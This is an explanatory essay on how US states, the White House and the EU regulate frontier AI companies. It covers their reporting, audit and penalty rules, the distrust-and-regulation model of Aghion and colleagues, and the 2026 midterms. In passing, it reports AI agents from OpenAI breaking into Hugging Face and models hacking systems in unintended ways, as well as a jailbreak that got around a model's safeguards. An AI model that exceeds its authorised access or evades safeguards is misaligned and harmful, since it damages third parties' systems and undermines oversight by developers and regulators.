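California already requires the largest AI companies to report serious safety incidents, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that will do the same. Requiring reports suggests that officials partly trust these companies, enough to rely on their reports instead of inspecting the models but not enough to accept a promise. This evidence is imperfect, because officials may also settle for a weak rule when they lack the votes, staff or legal power for a strong one.

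### From promises to audits

The table runs from the scheme that relies most on a company's word to the one that relies least.

| Scheme | What a company must show | Who receives it | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | That it has safety controls, a team to test them, an outside auditor and a board committee in charge | A committee of its own board | An outside auditor or evaluator | None |
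| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, and serious incidents within 15 days | The public and state officials | Nobody routinely | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours | The public and state officials | Nobody routinely | $1 million, then $3 million |
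| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A safety framework and a risk report on each of its most capable models | The European Commission's AI Office | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | That it obeys the law and has internal controls to make sure of it | An auditor, then state officials and the public | An independent auditor, every year | $1 million, then $3 million |

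President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promised more than California requires, since they agreed to hire auditors and SB 53 doesn't make them do so. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor. Each auditor reports to the company's own board, so officials may depend on the company to tell them about problems the auditor finds.

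An executive order of 2 June set up another voluntary scheme, in which companies give the government early access to their most advanced models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the requested period is 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Participating companies show officials the model itself, which is harder to embellish than a report. The terms are confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy organisations asked Trump in September to publish them. Until he does, the public has to rely on what the companies and the government say.

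The three state laws all apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and Illinois define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* estimates that only a handful of models exceed the training threshold today but about 30 will by 2027. The laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in practice means every major company.

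SB 53 requires a company to publish its own safety framework and follow it, and bars it from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. This gives outsiders some protection against a company that writes good rules and ignores them, but much less against one that rewrites them, because the company only has to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge in February 2026, and it did not prevent the withdrawal.

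In the EU, duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A company can show that it meets them by signing the code of practice or by other means. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in revenue would be €600 million, about 200 times the highest penalty in Illinois. The EU arguably relies on companies less than Illinois does, since its officials can examine the model itself. However, they may choose not to, while Illinois requires an audit every year.

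California and New York law have no equivalent to that audit, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), and Cooley (2026) describes it as a significant change from self-reported compliance. The auditor must have technical expertise in model safety and explain each way the company fell short. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state.

The audit has two weaknesses. The company hires its own auditor, who may not want to lose the client, a familiar problem in financial auditing. The auditor also checks only whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with vague danger thresholds, like those the safety index's reviewers criticised at Anthropic, could pass easily. Audits will do more good if the state also objects to frameworks that commit companies to too little.

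### Judging one company at a time

The EU code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. When the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed all of it. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

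Whether a company signed is a poor guide to its conduct. Mistral signed everything and then came last in the July 2026 safety index. xAI accepted the safety chapter and also failed, while Meta signed nothing and got a D+. Signing shows how a company prefers to deal with EU regulators. Meta still has to obey the underlying law.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the US and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could only comply by switching both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said the order letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first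 known American use of export controls of this kind.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, then ended the standoff by lifting the controls on 30 June. Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its models before release and would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

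It is hard to tell how much the government was judging the model and how much the company. Bove relays a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Amodei resisted. According to DW, the government only asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The jailbreak, Anthropic's refusal, or its quarrel with the Pentagon could explain the difference. The episode changes what "voluntary" means in the June executive order, because companies now know that the government may switch off a model they decline to share.

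Investigations are a milder way to act on distrust, because officials can demand documents before reaching a conclusion. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in. Neither inquiry is a finding of wrongdoing, but both could produce internal records that outsiders lack, such as those showing what a company's staff knew before a release.

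### How distrust could create demand for rules

Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) tried to explain in *Regulation and Distrust* why countries with less trust have more regulation. It seems natural that people who distrust companies want the government to control them, but it is less obvious why they would want this if they also distrust the government.

In their model, some people are "civic" and others are not. An uncivic person who starts a business makes money but harms everyone else, for instance by polluting. Society can let anyone start a business, or it can have officials control who may. Honest officials refuse everyone, because they can't tell good businesses from bad ones, and uncivic officials take bribes. Let α be the civic share of the population and e the harm done by each uncivic business, when the average business produces ½. Leaving out a tiny bonus for civic businesses,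 society's total gain is

without regulation: A = ½ − (1 − α)e

with regulation: R = ½(1 − α)²(¾ − e)

The second formula includes (1 − α)² because a regulated business opens only when an uncivic owner meets an uncivic official. If e is 1.5, the results are as follows.

| Civic share | Without regulation | With regulation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | −0.02 | No regulation |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.09 | Regulation |
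| 0% | −1.00 | −0.38 | Regulation |

In the last row, every official is corrupt, and people are still better off with regulation. The bribe costs ½, which keeps out the half of businesses that would earn less than that, all of which would have done harm. People can therefore want more control by officials they don't trust, as long as they expect businesses to do more harm without it.

Aghion and colleagues also argue that regulation increases distrust. Where officials can demand bribes, people benefit from being uncivic, so a society can remain in a state of heavy regulation and little trust.

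The main test of the model used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries whether most people can be trusted and how much confidence they have in companies and civil servants. Across up to 57 countries, distrust of other people explained about a third of the variation in how many steps it takes to open a business legally. Within the same country, holding age, gender, education and income constant, people with no confidence in major companies scored about 0.2 points higher on a 10-point scale of wanting the government to take more responsibility. Distrust of civil servants made no clear difference. In a separate survey of former communist countries, people who distrusted the government were 3 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy.

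These results support the idea that distrusting officials doesn't stop people from wanting government control. But 0.2 points out of 10 is small, and someone with left-wing views may both distrust companies and want a bigger state without either causing the other. The correlation across countries also disappears among poorer countries. Aghion and colleagues describe their evidence as consistent with distrust causing regulation, "if not proving" it.

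### Does the theory fit AI?

American opinion fits the pattern the model was built to explain. Pew found that even more Americans doubted the government than doubted the companies, yet Quinnipiac found overwhelming support for requiring companies to meet independent safety standards.

However, people may not want government control as such. In Anthropic's survey, they trusted independent experts about twice as much as the federal government. The model includes only two choices, control by officials or by nobody, but an outside audit is a third option for people who distrust both the company and the state. People could therefore support "independent" standards partly to avoid the government.

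The theory explains much less about when and where rules appear. Confidence in AI companies hardly changed between August 2024 and February 2026, while California and New York passed their laws. In Morning Consult's tracking, Europeans trust ChatGPT about as much as Americans do, but the EU has far more binding rules. This comparison is rough, because trust in a chatbot is not quite the same as trust in companies. Steady distrust seems to make rules popular more than it prompts any particular law.

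Genetically modified (GM) food is another example of this puzzle. British ministers spent years assuring people that beef was safe, then admitted in 1996 that mad cow disease had probably infected humans. This gave Europeans good reason to distrust food regulators, and many responded by demanding stricter regulation. The EU approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. In the US, polls showed large majorities for labelling GM food for years before Congress passed a labelling law in 2016. That law overrode Vermont's, which had just come into force. Technology companies would like a federal AI law that overrides state laws in the same way.

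The comparison with GM food labelling fails because a label lets a worried shopper buy something else, but nobody can avoid a cyberattack by choosing a different chatbot. Expert opinion also differs, since major scientific bodies found approved GM foods no riskier than ordinary ones, whereas many of the people who build AI say that it could be catastrophic.

Nuclear power is closer to AI in the size of the feared accident. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because people doubted that one agency could both promote and regulate reactors. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, regulators tightened their rules and the industry set up its own inspection body. Utilities had mostly stopped ordering reactors several years earlier, so the accident doesn't explain the end of the construction boom. AI models are harder to inspect than reactors, which stay in one place,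 need a licence to run and emit radiation that inspectors know how to measure. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy it, and auditors don't yet agree on how to test models.

### Why popular rules stall

Several obstacles can keep majority opinion in the United States from becoming federal law. One is that voters care more about other problems. Exit polls in the November 2026 congressional elections found that data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). A politician who ignores AI safety but promises lower prices may lose few votes.

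Trump called off the first signing of his AI executive order in May. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as saying he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China. PPC Land (2026) cites a consultant who attributed the delay to industry pushback, including from David Sacks. Both explanations could be true, since companies can use competition with China as an argument against regulation. The version Trump signed had a shorter review period, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called it an important step, according to Fortune (2026).

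Democratic leaders also have reasons to hesitate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction. On 1 December, Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI.

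Blocking a bill is also much easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats will have 56. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A lobbying group that opposes regulation therefore needs the support of only a minority in either chamber.

States have fewer of these obstacles, but they face pressure from the federal government. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In July the FTC proposed a statement that federal rules could override a law like Colorado's, so the agency has tried to shield AI companies from states while also investigating them. Colorado had already replaced its 2024 law with a weaker one in May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original, according to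 Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). No court had ruled, so the expense and uncertainty of the lawsuits may have been enough to make Colorado weaken its law.

### What the November elections showed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and many of them had campaigned against technology companies. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Lau and colleagues describe the question as covering both AI and data centres. If so, the poll doesn't separate voters worried about electricity bills from those worried about human extinction.

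Data centres clearly mattered in the midterms. Forty-three cities voted to restrict them, and 76% of voters would oppose one in their community. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line against data centres. But opposition to a noisy building that uses a lot of power is not a judgement of how carefully OpenAI tests its models. Data centres also weren't the main reason Democrats won. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump" and found that people who thought the economy was bad voted Democratic.

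The races that drew AI companies' money are closer to a test of safety policy. Public First, which wants stricter rules and receives money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and at least 41 of its 48 candidates won. These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that voters prefer light regulation.

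The two groups spent on opposite sides of a New York primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost. The result may have had more to do with other candidates and local issues than with AI, but writing a state law that most people would support evidently wasn't enough for him to win. The victory also had a financial cost for Leading the Future, because OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Greg Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation to the group.

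In South Carolina, groups opposed to regulation spent over $4 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Brad Carson of Public First, who took her defeat as proof that supporting data centres "can't help you", but one loss in such a bad year for Republicans can't prove that. The article also quotes a Republican lobbyist, Greta Joynes, whose opinion is more persuasive because it went against her own side. She said the message "beat China" did not resonate where it needed to.

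Some election winners had a record on AI regulation. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write the Colorado law that his state has since weakened, are going to the House. Their experience will help them draft bills, but those bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate.

### Rules that were already coming

The dates show that scandals did not cause most of the rules on AI companies, though people tend to assume that when a rule follows a scandal, the scandal caused it.

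| Action | When it began | Could the July break-in have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's powers over AI models | The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, with the date written in | No |
| SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | No |
| RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | No |
| Executive order on early access | Draft by May 2026, signed 2 June | No |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | 12 June 2026 | No |
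| SB 315 | Passed in May 2026, signed 6 July | No |
| FTC inquiry | Before OpenAI's disclosure, according to Axios | Not its start |
| FRONTIER Act, a House bill | Draft in June, introduced 23 July | Not its start |
| Senate inquiry into OpenAI | September 2026 | Yes |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Probably in part |

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the strictest state AI law, five days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the law was not a response to that attack. The Illinois House had passed it 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to anintent (2026), which cites NBC News. With that much support, the bill probably didn't need a scandal to pass.

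The executive order and the Fable 5 suspension did follow a change in perception, but the change seems to have been in how officials saw the technology. In April they had seen what Mythos could do to software. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) dates the administration's more cautious stance to two directives in the first week of June. The administration may have decided that models this capable were too dangerous to leave to any company's judgement. Nothing suggests that it had just discovered that AI companies were careless.

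The influence of the summer's incidents is clearer in the accord. It includes a request that companies prevent their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done. Officials responded to the year's most alarming failure with the scheme that relies most on the companies' word. Trump's opposition to binding rules explains that choice better than any trust he gained in the companies over the summer.

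The FRONTIER Act has changed the most since the election. Sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, it covers developers whose models pass the same training threshold as in the state laws. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, who objected to the ban's three-year length because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

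Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version in which the federal rules would be a minimum and stronger state laws would survive. Illinois could then keep its audits. The timing suggests that the election led to the change, most likely because Trahan's party had just won the House and she no longer had to concede as much. Voters may have caused this change without thinking about federal preemption. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, and someone will have to decide which state laws count as stronger.
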